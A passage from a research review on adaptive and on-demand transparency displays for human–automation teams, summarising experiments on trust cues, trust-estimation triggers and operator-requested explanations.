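With high trust (*k* = 1 or 2), showing either speed or position is enough. At *k* = 3, the method selects position alone. With the lowest trust (*k* = 4), it selects position and heading. The value of *k* could come from a questionnaire or from continuous measurements of the operator's behaviour or physiology. With continuous measurements, the display could adapt as trust changed.

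The trust condition exists because the automation controls whatever the operator cannot work out from the screen. Vinod and colleagues argue that an operator with little trust should not have to leave much to the automation, since this could reduce trust even further. An operator with high trust can delegate more and read less.

Vinod and colleagues applied the method to a standard computer model of a power grid with 54 generators. The task was to maintain the flow of power to one point in the network. The display could show the phases of the generators, which determine how power flows between them. They chose three levels of trust to represent normal, unusual and extreme conditions. The table gives the number of generators on the display when all 54 are running and when every other one is down.

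| Grid | High trust | Moderate trust | No trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generators running | 17 | 22 | 54 |
| Every other generator down | 15 | 17 | 28 |

When half the generators are down, the display needs fewer readings because one generator's phase gives information about others. At high trust, the display can leave out two of the 17 generators that define the task. Finding this solution took about 27 hours on a laptop-class processor, so a grid operator would need to compute the displays for such emergencies in advance. The search took less than ten seconds for the intact grid and was far faster than checking every combination.

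The index measures how much an operator could infer, which may differ greatly from what is useful. For the robot, it ranks position above speed even though the task concerns speed. In the intact grid at moderate trust, any five additional generators satisfy the condition, whether or not they relate to the operator's concern. Vinod and colleagues say that they address only the content of a display and leave its presentation to good design. But showing two fewer readings in the damaged grid helps only if operators can infer the missing phases from the others, and the paper reports no test with operators.

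The rule linking detail to trust also addresses only low trust. An operator who trusts the automation too much would see less of it, and so have less chance of discovering that this trust is misplaced. Vinod and colleagues acknowledge that excessive trust is a problem too, and say their work might be extended to address it. To calibrate trust, the amount of detail would have to depend on the gap between the operator's trust and the automation's reliability.

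### How well do the assumptions hold?

All of these calculations need a correct model. EVRI uses the same model to diagnose the fault and to estimate how good each decision would be, so if a fault is missing from the model, EVRI may assign no value to the readings that would reveal it. Horvitz and Barry list this problem as unresolved. They wanted the system to estimate how confident it should be in its diagnosis and to detect when a person was likely to have deeper insight.

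Vinod and colleagues make the related assumption that the automation correctly follows the operator's instructions. Yet an operator may distrust the automation precisely because it has stopped following them. The extra readings then still help only if the equations behind the display describe the faulty system.

Reading times are uncertain too. For simplicity, Horvitz and Barry treated the delay as a fixed function of the amount of information, but noted that the measures could include a range of possible times. They hoped that psychologists would find out how clutter causes delay and confusion, and how much layout changes hinder an operator. Assuming that each additional item adds a fixed delay would be wrong for the vehicle task, where students decided faster with the Recommender's full calculations than with its final scores alone.

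The assumption that the reader is rational is the hardest to defend. Horvitz and Barry dropped it in EVDI because a novice may not decide as the expert model would. They warned that even a good model of a user's beliefs may not predict the user's actions, since people may not combine their beliefs coherently. They were also concerned about the effort of building user models and hoped to learn them from data.

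Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* that the average benefit a person gets from an AI's signal equals the signal's value to an ideal reader minus a penalty for using it badly. This holds for common measures of error, such as squared error. If the penalty is larger than the value, an informative signal makes decisions worse on average.

Their main example of bad use is double-counting. People may treat advice as independent confirmation when it rests on evidence they have already seen. In the Shuttle example, suppose the odds of a real failure before the pressure drop are 1 to 16, and the drop is four times as likely with a real failure as with a bad sensor. The odds become 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and the operator should continue. A panel then expands to show a warning based on the same pressure reading. An operator who counts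 it as new evidence multiplies the odds by four again, gets 50%, and halts. If the true probability is still 20%, halting lowers the value of the decision from 80 to 48. The warning's EVRI would be zero, because an ideal reader would ignore it.

People can also fail to use information that is new to them. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed an earlier experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were fake. They defined 100% as the improvement an ideal decision-maker could achieve with all the available information, compared with guessing without any. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of this value and people's unaided judgements about 15%. After people saw the predictions, their decisions contained only about 30%. So when an operator doesn't benefit from an item on the screen, that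 is weak evidence that the item lacked useful information.

Guo and colleagues also tried to calculate which information people were missing. They collected people's decisions in advance and estimated what an AI's prediction could add to them, rather than asking trainers to describe a typical user. In their experiment, 421 people estimated house prices, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. Two of the six facts about each house had uninformative labels such as "Feature X", so they were useful to the AI but of little use to people. One group saw how much each fact had moved the AI's prediction. Another saw the same explanation with highlights on the facts that accounted for most of what the prediction could add to people's own decisions.

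People's average error fell by 6.94 percentage points with the highlights, compared with 5.88 points with the ordinary explanation and 5.96 points with the prediction alone. This advantage of about one percentage point came in a task that Guo and colleagues had designed so that the AI would have something to add. When they used a second AI that was about as accurate but had no access to the disguised facts, the error fell by only 5.31 points with highlights.

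## Which signals should trigger the display of extra information, and do such triggers work?

The value of revealing an item depends on what the operator already believes, which a display manager cannot observe. Most adaptive displays tested with people therefore use a trigger that responds to a measurable signal. Four kinds of signal are common, and each can set off the trigger at the wrong moment.

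| Signal | Example of a trigger | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's choices | The operator keeps using the automation in conditions where it does badly | The operator has a good reason, such as lack of time |
| Estimated trust or workload | Estimated trust passes a set level | The automation deserves the trust, or the estimate is wrong |
| The situation | A storm begins | The operator has already noticed and adjusted |
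| The automation's confidence | Confidence falls below 50% | The automation is confident and wrong |

The trigger may bring up more of the automation's reasoning, but often it brings up only a trust cue. This is a message or signal meant to make the operator reconsider how much to rely on the system.

### Watching what the operator chooses

Trust is hard to measure during a task, but choices are easy to record. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, therefore define over-trust and under-trust in a way that a program can partly read from behaviour. They use four probabilities:

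- *P*(auto) is the probability that the automation does the task correctly.
- *P*(trust) is the operator's estimate of *P*(auto).
- *P*(man) is the probability that the operator does the task correctly by hand.
- *P̂*(man) is the operator's estimate of *P*(man), or self-confidence.

The definitions are then:

- over-trust: *P*(trust) > *P̂*(man) and *P*(man) > *P*(auto)
- under-trust: *P*(trust) < *P̂*(man) and *P*(man) < *P*(auto)

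An over-trusting operator thinks the automation is better at the task than they are, when it is actually worse. Operators reveal this belief by handing the task to the automation, since they presumably expect it to do better. The display manager needs another source of information to determine whether the automation is actually worse.

Under these definitions, a mistaken belief about the automation counts only if it changes what the operator does. Suppose the automation is right 50% of the time, but the operator believes it is right 70% of the time and expects to be right 85% of the time by hand. The operator will do the task themselves, so the mistaken belief does no harm.

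In the experiment, participants flew a simulated drone along a road to check for potholes. At each checkpoint, they could use the drone's automatic inspection, which took about 10 seconds, or study the image themselves, which took about 15. The detection rule flagged a checkpoint if the participant chose automatic inspection when manual inspection was better. A cue appeared at a flagged checkpoint only if at least one of the previous two had also been flagged.

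The weather was good for the first six checkpoints, and the automatic inspection was right 90% of the time. Then a thunderstorm began and its reliability fell to 50%. An on-screen indicator constantly showed every participant this reliability. One group received no cues. The others received a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or the words "This choice might not be a good idea." The cue came just after the participant chose the automatic inspection.

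Okamura and Yamada analysed the 116 of 194 participants who inspected at least 15 checkpoints in time. The other 78 had accidentally flown the drone away from the route. The table gives the results for the last six of the 15 checkpoints, all during the storm. Sensitivity here measures how well participant and drone together distinguished damaged road from undamaged road.

| Cue | Share inspected by hand | Sensitivity *d′* | Accuracy |
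|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Triangle | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Tone | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Words | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Cartoon drone | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

The group without cues inspected 15% of checkpoints by hand in good weather and 22% in the storm. This rise was not significant, even though the indicator showed that the automation had become much worse. The verbal cue led to significantly more manual inspection and higher sensitivity than no cue. The other three cues did not differ significantly from no cue on either measure, and accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups. Okamura and Yamada suggest that the verbal cue worked best because it referred to the choice, so people knew what to reconsider, whereas a triangle or a tone gives only a general warning.

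The verbal cue may have done no more than persuade people to switch to inspecting by hand. During the storm, participants were right about 86% of the time when they inspected by hand, while the automation was right half the time. At those rates, a group that inspects 63% of checkpoints by hand should be right about 73% of the time, and a group that inspects 22% by hand about 58%. These figures are close to the 72% and 60% in the table. Because switching was the right response throughout the storm, the cue could raise accuracy without helping anyone judge a particular inspection. Similarly, rejecting low-confidence advice was the right response in the icing experiment by McGuirl and Sarter.

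Detecting over-trust was equally easy. It depends on whether the participant or the automation is better at the task, and Okamura and Yamada built in the assumption that the automation was better in good weather and people were better in the storm. The participants' scores confirmed this assumption. But because the detector never had to estimate either ability, the experiment did not expose operators to the mistakes that a real detector would make. Okamura and Yamada suggest that designers could calculate the automation's reliability from models of its sensors and algorithms, and the operator's ability from practice runs.

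The experiment also cannot show that the rule picked good moments for the cue, because no group saw the same words at random times or once when the storm began. A display manager that responded only to thunder might have worked as well.

The storm scenario tested only over-trust. In a second experiment with 70 participants, Okamura and Yamada found that a simple cue significantly improved trust calibration for both over-trust and under-trust (*Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*).

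### Predicting what a cue would change

A rule that waits for repeated mistakes lets the operator make them first. *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023) describes Pred-RC, a method meant to act earlier. It uses a neural network to predict how likely the operator is to hand the next task to the AI, both with and without a cue, based on the task and the history of earlier tasks, cues and choices. Horvitz and Barry's EVDI also compares an operator's likely actions with and without an item on the screen, but Pred-RC learns to predict these actions from data.

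Let *p* be the AI's probability of success on the task, *r*₁ the predicted probability that the operator will use the AI after seeing the cue, and *r*₀ the same probability without the cue. Pred-RC shows the cue if

|*r*₀ − *p*| − |*r*₁ − *p*| > *θ*

The left side is how much closer the cue would bring the operator's reliance to the AI's real chance of success. A higher threshold *θ* means fewer cues. Fukuchi and Yamada print the inequality the other way round, but their explanation of the threshold requires this direction.

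For each of 60 images of distorted characters, like those websites use to keep out bots, participants chose between typing the characters themselves and leaving them to an AI. The cue was the AI's confidence. The AI was trained on only two of the four styles of image, so it was good at some styles and bad at others, and was right on half of the images overall.

For one image, the AI had an 85.4% chance of success. The network predicted a 34.9% chance that the participant would use the AI without the cue and a 65.7% chance with it. The cue would cut the gap between the AI's chance of success and the predicted chance of use from 50.5 to 19.7 percentage points, so Pred-RC showed it. The participant used the AI, which was right.

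Fukuchi and Yamada first collected choices from 151 people who saw cues at random, at frequencies from never to always. After training on these data, the network predicted about 82% of choices correctly. They then tested Pred-RC on 52 new people. With random cues, people chose less well the fewer cues they saw, but reducing the number of cues made little difference when Pred-RC selected them. This is better evidence about timing than the drone experiment provides, because the comparison group also received cues. However, that group came from the earlier data collection, so people were not randomly assigned to the two kinds of cues.

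The method also failed for one participant, who used the AI for three images, watched it fail each time, and stopped using it. For the fifth image, the network still predicted about a 96% chance that this person would use the AI, with or without a cue, so no cue appeared. The participant did the image by hand, although the AI would have got it right. Fukuchi and Yamada suspect that the network had learned that people usually trusted the AI with blue-background images like this one, and gave too little weight to the failures this person had just seen.

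Pred-RC also doesn't account for the operator's own ability, unlike the inequalities for over-trust and under-trust. Participants were right on 84.4% of the images they kept. Someone that accurate should always keep an image if the AI has a 70% chance of being right on it, but Pred-RC is designed to produce a 70% chance that they hand it over. The difference mattered less in this task because the AI's chances of success were mostly close to 0 or 100%.

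Other researchers have built the predictive part of such a trigger without connecting it to a display. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, simulated operators who decide by recalling past experiences with an automated assistant for visual search. The simulation matched people's decisions about when to rely on the assistant, and its estimate of reliability matched their ratings. Lebiere and colleagues consider using these predictions to adapt transparency. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) proposes an indicator of when to trust an AI, based on an algorithm that learns which option works best in each kind of situation. The indicator improved results when applied to data from earlier experiments, but its effect on people who see it is still unknown.

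### Estimating trust and workload

A person's choice can also be evidence of a state of mind that lasts from one decision to the next. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) modelled trust and workload as hidden states of this kind and used estimates of both to set the level of transparency before each decision.

Their participants searched simulated buildings for gunmen. A robot surveyed each building first and recommended light or heavy armour. A search took three seconds in light armour and seven in heavy armour. Anyone who met gunmen in light armour lost another 20 seconds. The robot was right 70% of the time, and its report came in three forms:

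- Low transparency gave the robot's finding and its recommendation.
- Medium transparency added a bar with the level of danger that the robot had measured.
- High transparency also added seven thermal images from inside the building.

Half of the buildings contained gunmen, so when the robot recommended light armour, there was still a 30% chance of meeting them. A participant who followed this advice without checking would lose an average of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds, compared with 7 seconds for heavy armour. A participant who could not check the robot would therefore have done best to wear heavy armour every time. The thermal images made the light-armour advice useful by letting participants tell when it was right.

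In the model, trust and workload are each either high or low. Whether the participant follows or rejects the recommendation is evidence about trust, and how long they take to decide is evidence about workload. These states can change with the recommendation, whether the robot's previous recommendation was right, and the level of transparency. Akash and colleagues estimated the model's probabilities from data on 196 people who had completed one mission at each transparency level.

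After every decision, the program updates its belief about the participant. If *b*(*s*) is the probability of state *s* before the decision, *a* stands for the three influences and *o* for the observed behaviour, the new belief is

*b′*(*s′*) ∝ *p*(*o* | *s′*) Σ *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*)

The sum predicts the new state from the old one. The factor in front corrects this prediction according to how well the state explains the behaviour. The symbol ∝ means the program rescales the results so that they add up to one.

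Suppose the sum gives an 80% probability of high trust, and the participant then rejects the recommendation. According to the fitted model, people reject 2.1% of recommendations when trust is high and 99.7% when it is low. Multiplying each trust level's probability by its rejection rate gives 0.8 × 0.021 = 0.017 for high trust and 0.2 × 0.997 = 0.199 for low trust, so the probability of high trust drops to about 8%. "Trust" in this model is therefore close to a record of the last choice, although the mathematics allows it to change more gradually.

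In the workload estimate, a decision that takes more than about 1.2 seconds counts as evidence of high workload, so an operator who pauses to examine the thermal images may look overloaded.

To choose a level of transparency, the program combines two rewards:

*R* = *ζR*(decision) + (1 − *ζ*)*R*(speed)

The decision reward subtracts the seconds a person is expected to lose through their choice of armour, and the speed reward subtracts the seconds they spend choosing. For each combination of trust and workload, the program calculates the expected reward from each level of transparency over this decision and later ones. It weights these values by its current estimate of how likely each combination is, then picks the level with the highest total.

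Akash and colleagues calculated three policies. The policy with *ζ* = 0.50 never showed the thermal images, because they took too long to examine. It added the danger bar when the robot recommended light armour and trust and workload were both probably high. The policies with *ζ* = 0.91 and 0.95 showed the thermal images when trust was very probably high, so that participants would not accept a wrong recommendation unchecked.

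In the fitted model, people with high workload were more likely to return to low workload with medium transparency than with low transparency, so the model does not fully support hiding information from overloaded operators. Akash and colleagues suggest that the low-transparency report may have confused people about what to do, so they took longer to decide.

They tested the three policies in two further experiments with 100 and 97 participants. Among the fixed displays, high transparency led to the best decisions, while low and medium transparency led to faster ones. All three adaptive policies fell between fixed low and fixed high transparency in both decision quality and speed. As *ζ* rose, the results moved closer to those of fixed high transparency. With *ζ* = 0.91, participants made better decisions than with fixed medium transparency, but took longer.

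These results show that a designer can adjust the balance between speed and accuracy by changing one number, but not that using estimates of trust and workload made the thermal images appear when they were most useful. Akash and colleagues did not test a display that switched between low and high transparency at random, which would presumably also have produced intermediate results. They also caution that their model leaves out any effect of the switching itself, because they fitted it to missions with constant transparency.

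### Responding to the situation

A display manager can respond to events instead of guessing the operator's mental state. In the 2022 MIT thesis *Situational Cueing for Trust Calibration in Automated Systems*, Forsey-Smerek tested trust cues that appeared when a change in the environment or the type of task significantly affected how much the operator should trust the automation. The 64 participants, who took part in a simulation of mission operations, generally called the cues helpful but not required.

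That verdict applies to a trigger that fires whether or not the operator has already reacted. Unneeded cues can also lead operators to stop paying attention and miss a justified cue later. Forsey-Smerek found that people thought less of the cues when they appeared too often. Because of limitations in how the experiment was run, the thesis could not establish whether the cues improved trust calibration.

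A display can avoid unneeded cues by checking whether the operator has seen the change. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) did this with an eye tracker in *Eyes on the Mission*. Twenty-five military students each commanded a simulated mission in which three uninhabited vehicles searched for missile threats to a convoy. The information covered three wall displays and a tabletop. When a vehicle was lost or the convoy entered a threatened area, a message, a change of colour or a blinking box appeared on the relevant part of the map display, but only if the participant did not look there within three seconds.

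Participants performed significantly better with the cues than without them. Yet 88% did not notice the cues, perhaps because they took the messages for an ordinary part of the display. This suggests that the cues were not very distracting. But the study compared the cues only with no cues, so the same messages might have helped just as much if they had appeared after every critical change.

Gaze is also an imperfect sign of understanding. Jei and colleagues found that participants who looked at critical areas longer and more often tended to perform worse. A person may stare at a warning because they can't make sense of it, and this trigger would then not display the extra information that could help them.

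The automation's confidence can also serve as a trigger, if it is accurate enough. In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) asked 16 engineers and scientists at HRL Laboratories, a research company, to label images together with a classifier that was right 80% of the time. For each of 50 images, the screen showed either a request for help or a message that the classifier needed no help. The participant then had five seconds to decide whether to supply the label.

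Every participant worked with two versions of the classifier that were equally accurate but measured confidence differently. The baseline version used the probability that the classifier assigned to its chosen label, which is often high even when the label is wrong. The other used a separate neural network trained to predict whether the label was right. The table gives the averages for the first eight participants.

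| Per session of 50 images | Baseline confidence | Trained confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels left uncorrected | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Needless takeovers | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Final labels correct | 90% | 95% |

With the worse signal, people made about twice as many mistakes of both kinds, which shows how much the quality of the trigger matters. The differences were statistically significant, and the other eight participants showed the same pattern. The experiment does not compare an adaptive display with a fixed one, because both versions requested help selectively.

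In the first round, a request for help appeared when the classifier's confidence was below a limit, initially 50%. The limit fell by five points each time the participant ignored a request and rose by five each time they intervened without one. This spares people requests that they consider pointless, but an over-trusting operator who ignores justified requests will also receive fewer of them, and so have to catch more wrong labels unprompted. In the second round, Warmsley and colleagues replaced the limit with a neural network that used estimated trust and the classifier's confidence to predict whether the participant would help. Because the network predicts what operators will do rather than what they should do, it can also reproduce a habit of ignoring justified requests.

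### More detail at low trust or at high trust?

Trust-based triggers differ on whether to show more information when trust is low or when it is high. The sensor-selection method of Vinod and colleagues shows more when trust is low, so it does not address over-trust. The policies of Akash and colleagues that favour good decisions show the most when trust is high, so that the operator checks before agreeing, but distrustful operators may then see only a recommendation and no reason to accept it.

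*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on this conflict. Each participant made 30 decisions. For each one, they answered a question alone, saw an AI's prediction and confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions of symptoms.

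Doctors' trust in the AI predicted whether they would wrongly accept or reject its diagnosis. In cases where the doctor had first chosen a different diagnosis from the AI's, doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason showed users an explanation supporting the AI's answer when their trust was below 5, and a counter-explanation giving reasons the answer might be wrong when it was above 8. Each kind reduced the mistake it was aimed at, and in a further experiment people who received both made the best decisions overall. The conflict therefore comes partly from treating transparency as a single quantity. A distrustful operator can benefit from reasons to accept the advice and an over-trusting one from reasons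 to doubt it, so adding or removing the same detail will not serve both.

This is also one of the few experiments that compared a trigger with showing the same information all the time. Supporting explanations shown all the time helped less than selective ones and made the doctors less accurate than no explanations. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who see every explanation see many misleading ones and lose trust in explanations. Counter-explanations shown all the time also helped less than selective ones, and when the AI was overconfident, they left high-trust users worse off than no explanation did. The comparison favours the trigger, but the statistical tests covered only the difference between selective explanations and none, and each group had only 20 or 30 people.

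An interruption can help users with high trust even if it adds no information. When these users had to wait ten seconds before they could answer, they accepted wrong advice less often. A ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not help users with low trust. This suggests that distrustful users need a reason to change their minds, whereas time to reconsider is mainly what helps trusting users. Users who received a supporting explanation also had to wait, for 15 seconds, so the wait may have caused some of the explanation's apparent effect.

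The approach also worked when a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, replaced the simulated AI used in the earlier experiments. Thirty people used the model with explanations selected according to trust, and another thirty used it without them.

| Result | No explanations | Selected by trust |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
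| Correct decisions when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

All of these triggers used the trust that people had just reported. Operators at work will rarely stop to rate their trust after each decision, and they may not learn the right answer until much later. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tried five ways of estimating trust from the record of the interaction, such as the AI's accuracy on the last five questions. They scored each method with F1, which combines the share of real cases that the method finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. No method scored above 0.5 for either high or low trust. A method would score 0.5 if it missed half of the real cases and half of its alarms were false.

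High trust is not necessarily over-trust, so a rule that shows counter-arguments when trust is high would also show them to users who rightly trust an excellent AI, and might lead them to reject good advice. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this and suggest comparing trust with the AI's actual trustworthiness.

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that detects over-trust and under-trust during a conversation. It subtracts an estimate of the system's trustworthiness from an estimate of the user's trust, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A gap above a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task, counts as over-trust, and an equally large negative gap counts as under-trust. The trust estimate comes from the user's ratings and from whether they accept the answers. The trustworthiness estimate comes from a researcher's record of the flaws or corrections they secretly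 add to the answers.

Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, which produced 144 recorded steps. Every session began with a false alarm, because the program classified all users as under-trusting before they had seen a single answer. The estimate of trustworthiness started at 0.925, the language model's score on a general knowledge test, and no user initially trusted the chatbot that much. The program's standard message for under-trusting users told them that they could rely on the system.

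Timing caused another error. The program lowered its estimate of trustworthiness as soon as the researcher added a flaw, but could not update its estimate of trust until the user had read and rated the answer. In one session, the gap between the two estimates therefore jumped to 0.38 and the program recorded over-trust, but the user's trust fell at the next step because they had noticed the problem.

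The standard warnings had little effect. When a warning appeared by itself, estimated trust stayed the same on 21 of 26 over-trust steps. The researchers also tried adding explanations that gave more context but did not correct the answer. On four over-trust steps, these raised estimated trust three times and narrowed the gap only once. Four cases prove little, but they fit the results of Srinivasan and Thomason, which also count against showing an explanation that makes the automation more convincing to someone who already trusts it too much.

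## Is it better to let operators ask for the detail themselves?

A display manager that relies on triggers can only estimate when the operator needs more detail. An adaptable display lets the operator decide when to open the extra information, with a click or a spoken request. In the vehicle task, operators would know that the graphs were closed only because they had not opened them, so they would have no reason to take closed graphs as a sign that the mission was easy. Some researchers prefer operator control for automation in general, as the title of Calhoun's *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation* (2022) shows.

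### Do people read what they did not ask for?

Tatasciore and colleagues had another reason to expect adaptable displays to work. According to theories of attention, people seek out information they expect to be useful for their task, and process it more deeply. Someone who opens the graphs has presumably judged them worth reading, so they may study them closely enough to notice a missing symbol.

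People often don't read information they didn't ask for. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. The researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer in one explanation. Of the participants who passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the hidden instruction. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

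These participants seem to have rationed their reading rather than simply been careless. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% before they saw the AI's suggestion to 72.3% afterwards, and those who decided quickly were no less accurate than those who took their time. When the AI agreed with their first choice, they made their final choice in about 46% less time. The hidden instruction was in an easy case where everyone who saw it had already chosen the same answer as the AI.

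People already decide how much of an explanation to read, even when the display always shows it. With an adaptable display, they would probably leave the explanation closed in the cases where they now skim it, including those where they and the AI have made the same mistake. Spillner and colleagues did not test whether people read an explanation more closely after asking for it.

### The difficulty of knowing when to ask

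An operator who has to ask for detail must first realise that it might help. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) describes how people choosing between automation and manual control may not recognise that they have an alternative, or may misjudge how useful each option is. A closed panel can lead to both errors, since an operator can forget that it exists or underestimate what it contains.

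A simple rule shows what the operator has to judge. Let *q* be the chance that the detail prevents a mistake, *L* the loss from that mistake, and *c* the cost in time and effort of reading the detail. Opening it is worthwhile if

*q* × *L* > *c*

Suppose an operator loses 10 points for a mistake and the equivalent of 1 point for studying the graphs. The graphs are then worth opening if they have more than a 10% chance of preventing a mistake. If the penalty for a mistake is 20 points, the chance only has to be more than 5%.

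Estimating *q* is the hard part, because the operator, unlike a display manager that calculates EVRI, has to do it without seeing the graphs. An overconfident operator will put *q* close to zero and leave the graphs closed. Estimating *q* for every decision also takes some effort, even if the operator never opens a graph.

### What students chose to see

Few experiments have addressed this question. Those reviewed by van de Merwe and colleagues compared displays on which the researchers had set the amount of detail. Tatasciore and colleagues therefore added an adaptable display to both of their new experiments on the vehicle task and compared it with displays fixed at low and high transparency. The Recommender was again right on 80% of missions.

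In the first experiment, students studied each mission for six seconds, rated its difficulty from 1 to 10 and then chose low or high transparency. They had to choose before they saw the Recommender's advice, so they could not ask for more detail in response to a suspicious recommendation. In the second experiment, the advice appeared at once with low transparency, and students could open the remaining detail at any time. Opening it caused no delay and little clutter. Tatasciore and colleagues had avoided such drawbacks because people in a pilot study were already reluctant to choose high transparency.

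| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 73 | 88 |
| Missions on which they chose high transparency | 39% | 43% |
| Participants who never chose it | 16% | 24% |
| Participants who always chose it | 5% | 14% |
| Workload compared with fixed displays | Higher | No significant difference |

Difficulty influenced the choice. In the first experiment, students rated the difficulty of missions on which they chose high transparency at 5.5 on average, compared with 3.9 for the others. After the second experiment, 63% of those who had opened the graphs at least once said they did so because a mission seemed difficult.

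In the first experiment, higher stakes did not significantly change how often students chose high transparency. Each mission was labelled low or high risk, and a wrong choice on a high-risk mission cost students more of their bonus. They chose high transparency on 37% of low-risk missions and 40% of high-risk ones, although by the rule above, a larger loss should justify opening the graphs more often. Tatasciore and colleagues think it unlikely that students felt too little was at stake, because the same kind of bonus had led people to check advice more and reject more wrong advice in an earlier vehicle experiment.

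Students with the adaptable display were no more accurate overall than students with either fixed display. In the first experiment, their hit rate was 91%, compared with 88% for fixed low transparency and 92% for fixed high transparency. They got about three quarters of the improvement in hit rate by opening the graphs on 39% of missions. If they had opened the graphs on a random 39%, the expected hit rate would have been about 89.6%. The extra 1.4 points might reflect good choices about when to open the graphs, but the difference is too small to tell, given the rounded averages and 73 students.

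Nothing in the results suggests that students read the graphs more critically because they had asked for them. Correct rejection rates did not differ significantly among the three displays in either experiment. In the first experiment, students were also more inclined to accept advice with the adaptable display than with fixed low transparency (average bias of −0.42 versus −0.30).

One explanation is that the graphs helped little in these experiments, so choosing when to see them could not help much either. This is plausible for the first experiment, where fixed high transparency did not improve discrimination. It is less convincing for the second, whose results were closer to the benefit in the group's pooled analysis. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that students may also have misjudged the difficulty of missions or their own ability, but hesitate to conclude that students opened the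 graphs too rarely. Because students tended to open the graphs on harder missions, comparing accuracy with and without them would not show how much they had helped.

The evidence on workload is mixed partly because the experiments measured it differently. In the first experiment, students rated workload once after the adaptable missions and once after a block that mixed the two fixed displays. They rated workload higher for the adaptable display, even though its block was half as long. In the second experiment, each display had its own block and students rated workload after every mission. This method is more precise, and its results give less reason to worry about the effort of choosing.

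Experienced operators might choose better than these students, who were still improving at the end of the experiments. Tatasciore and colleagues also expect people to ask for more detail when the automation is less reliable.

### Choosing parts of an explanation

Tatasciore and colleagues knew of only one earlier study of anything like an adaptable display. Mor Vered and four co-authors described an experiment on "demand-driven transparency" in a short paper in the workshop proceedings *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (Madumal, Singh and colleagues, 2018). Thirty-six students used uninhabited vehicles to watch over sites on land and at sea. An automated planner proposed two plans, and the student had to pick the better one or judge neither suitable.

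The planner's explanation had three parts: the facts as the planner perceived them, its inferences from them, and its predictions, with their uncertainty. In the demand-driven version, students opened whichever parts they wanted, in any order, whereas in the sequential version they had to step through the explanation in a fixed order.

| Average result | On demand | Step by step | Significant difference? |
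|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 55.0% | 50.6% | No |
| Response time | 55.5 | 65.0 | Yes |
| Trust rating | 4.04 | 3.66 | Yes |
| Usability rating | 2.23 | 2.13 | No |

The workshop paper labels the response times as percentages, presumably by mistake, so their unit is uncertain. It also concludes that demand-driven transparency reduced workload, but its results include no measure of workload. The time saved is good evidence against making people click through an explanation they don't need. It is weaker evidence for adaptable displays in general, because the students might have been just as fast with a single screen showing all three parts at once.

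*Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents* (Vered, Howe and colleagues, 2020) is a journal article with the same title, five authors and two conditions as the paper above. Its abstract also reports higher trust, with performance that stayed level or sometimes improved. The two papers probably describe the same experiment, although the abstract gives no number of participants that could confirm this, so they should not count as two independent results.

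According to Tatasciore and colleagues, people in the demand-driven condition of Vered's study chose high transparency on 68% of trials, far more often than the students in their own vehicle task did. The need for help may have been more obvious in Vered's planning task, since people performed poorly even with an explanation. The students in the vehicle task accepted about nine out of ten correct recommendations and may have felt they were managing well enough.

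### Asking under time pressure

An operator in a hurry may not have time to ask. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (Taylor, Wang and Jeon, 2023) tested this in a driving simulator with 30 people. The car mostly drove itself but sometimes asked the driver to take over, for example in fog or at road works. A small humanoid robot announced these events. The "proactive" version immediately explained what was happening and why. The "on-demand" version first announced only what was happening, and drivers could say "more information" to hear why.

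Nine of the 30 drivers never asked for more, and only three asked about more than four events. Drivers reported more effort with the on-demand robot, and 60% preferred the proactive one. They did not differ significantly in how long they took to regain control with each robot. Some drivers liked the on-demand robot because it was concise and gave them a sense of control. Others said the missing information made them anxious, or that having to ask for it could be dangerous when they had to act quickly.

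These comparisons are not entirely fair to the on-demand robot. Every driver used the proactive robot first, so that they would know what they could later request. By the second drive, they may have learned enough about the car's announcements that they had little need to ask.

One result favours the on-demand robot. Half of the drivers had robots that were always accurate, and the other half had robots that gave some false information. With on-demand robots, drivers obeyed fewer takeover requests from an inaccurate robot than from an accurate one, but there was no significant difference with proactive robots. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the full explanation made the inaccurate robot too convincing.

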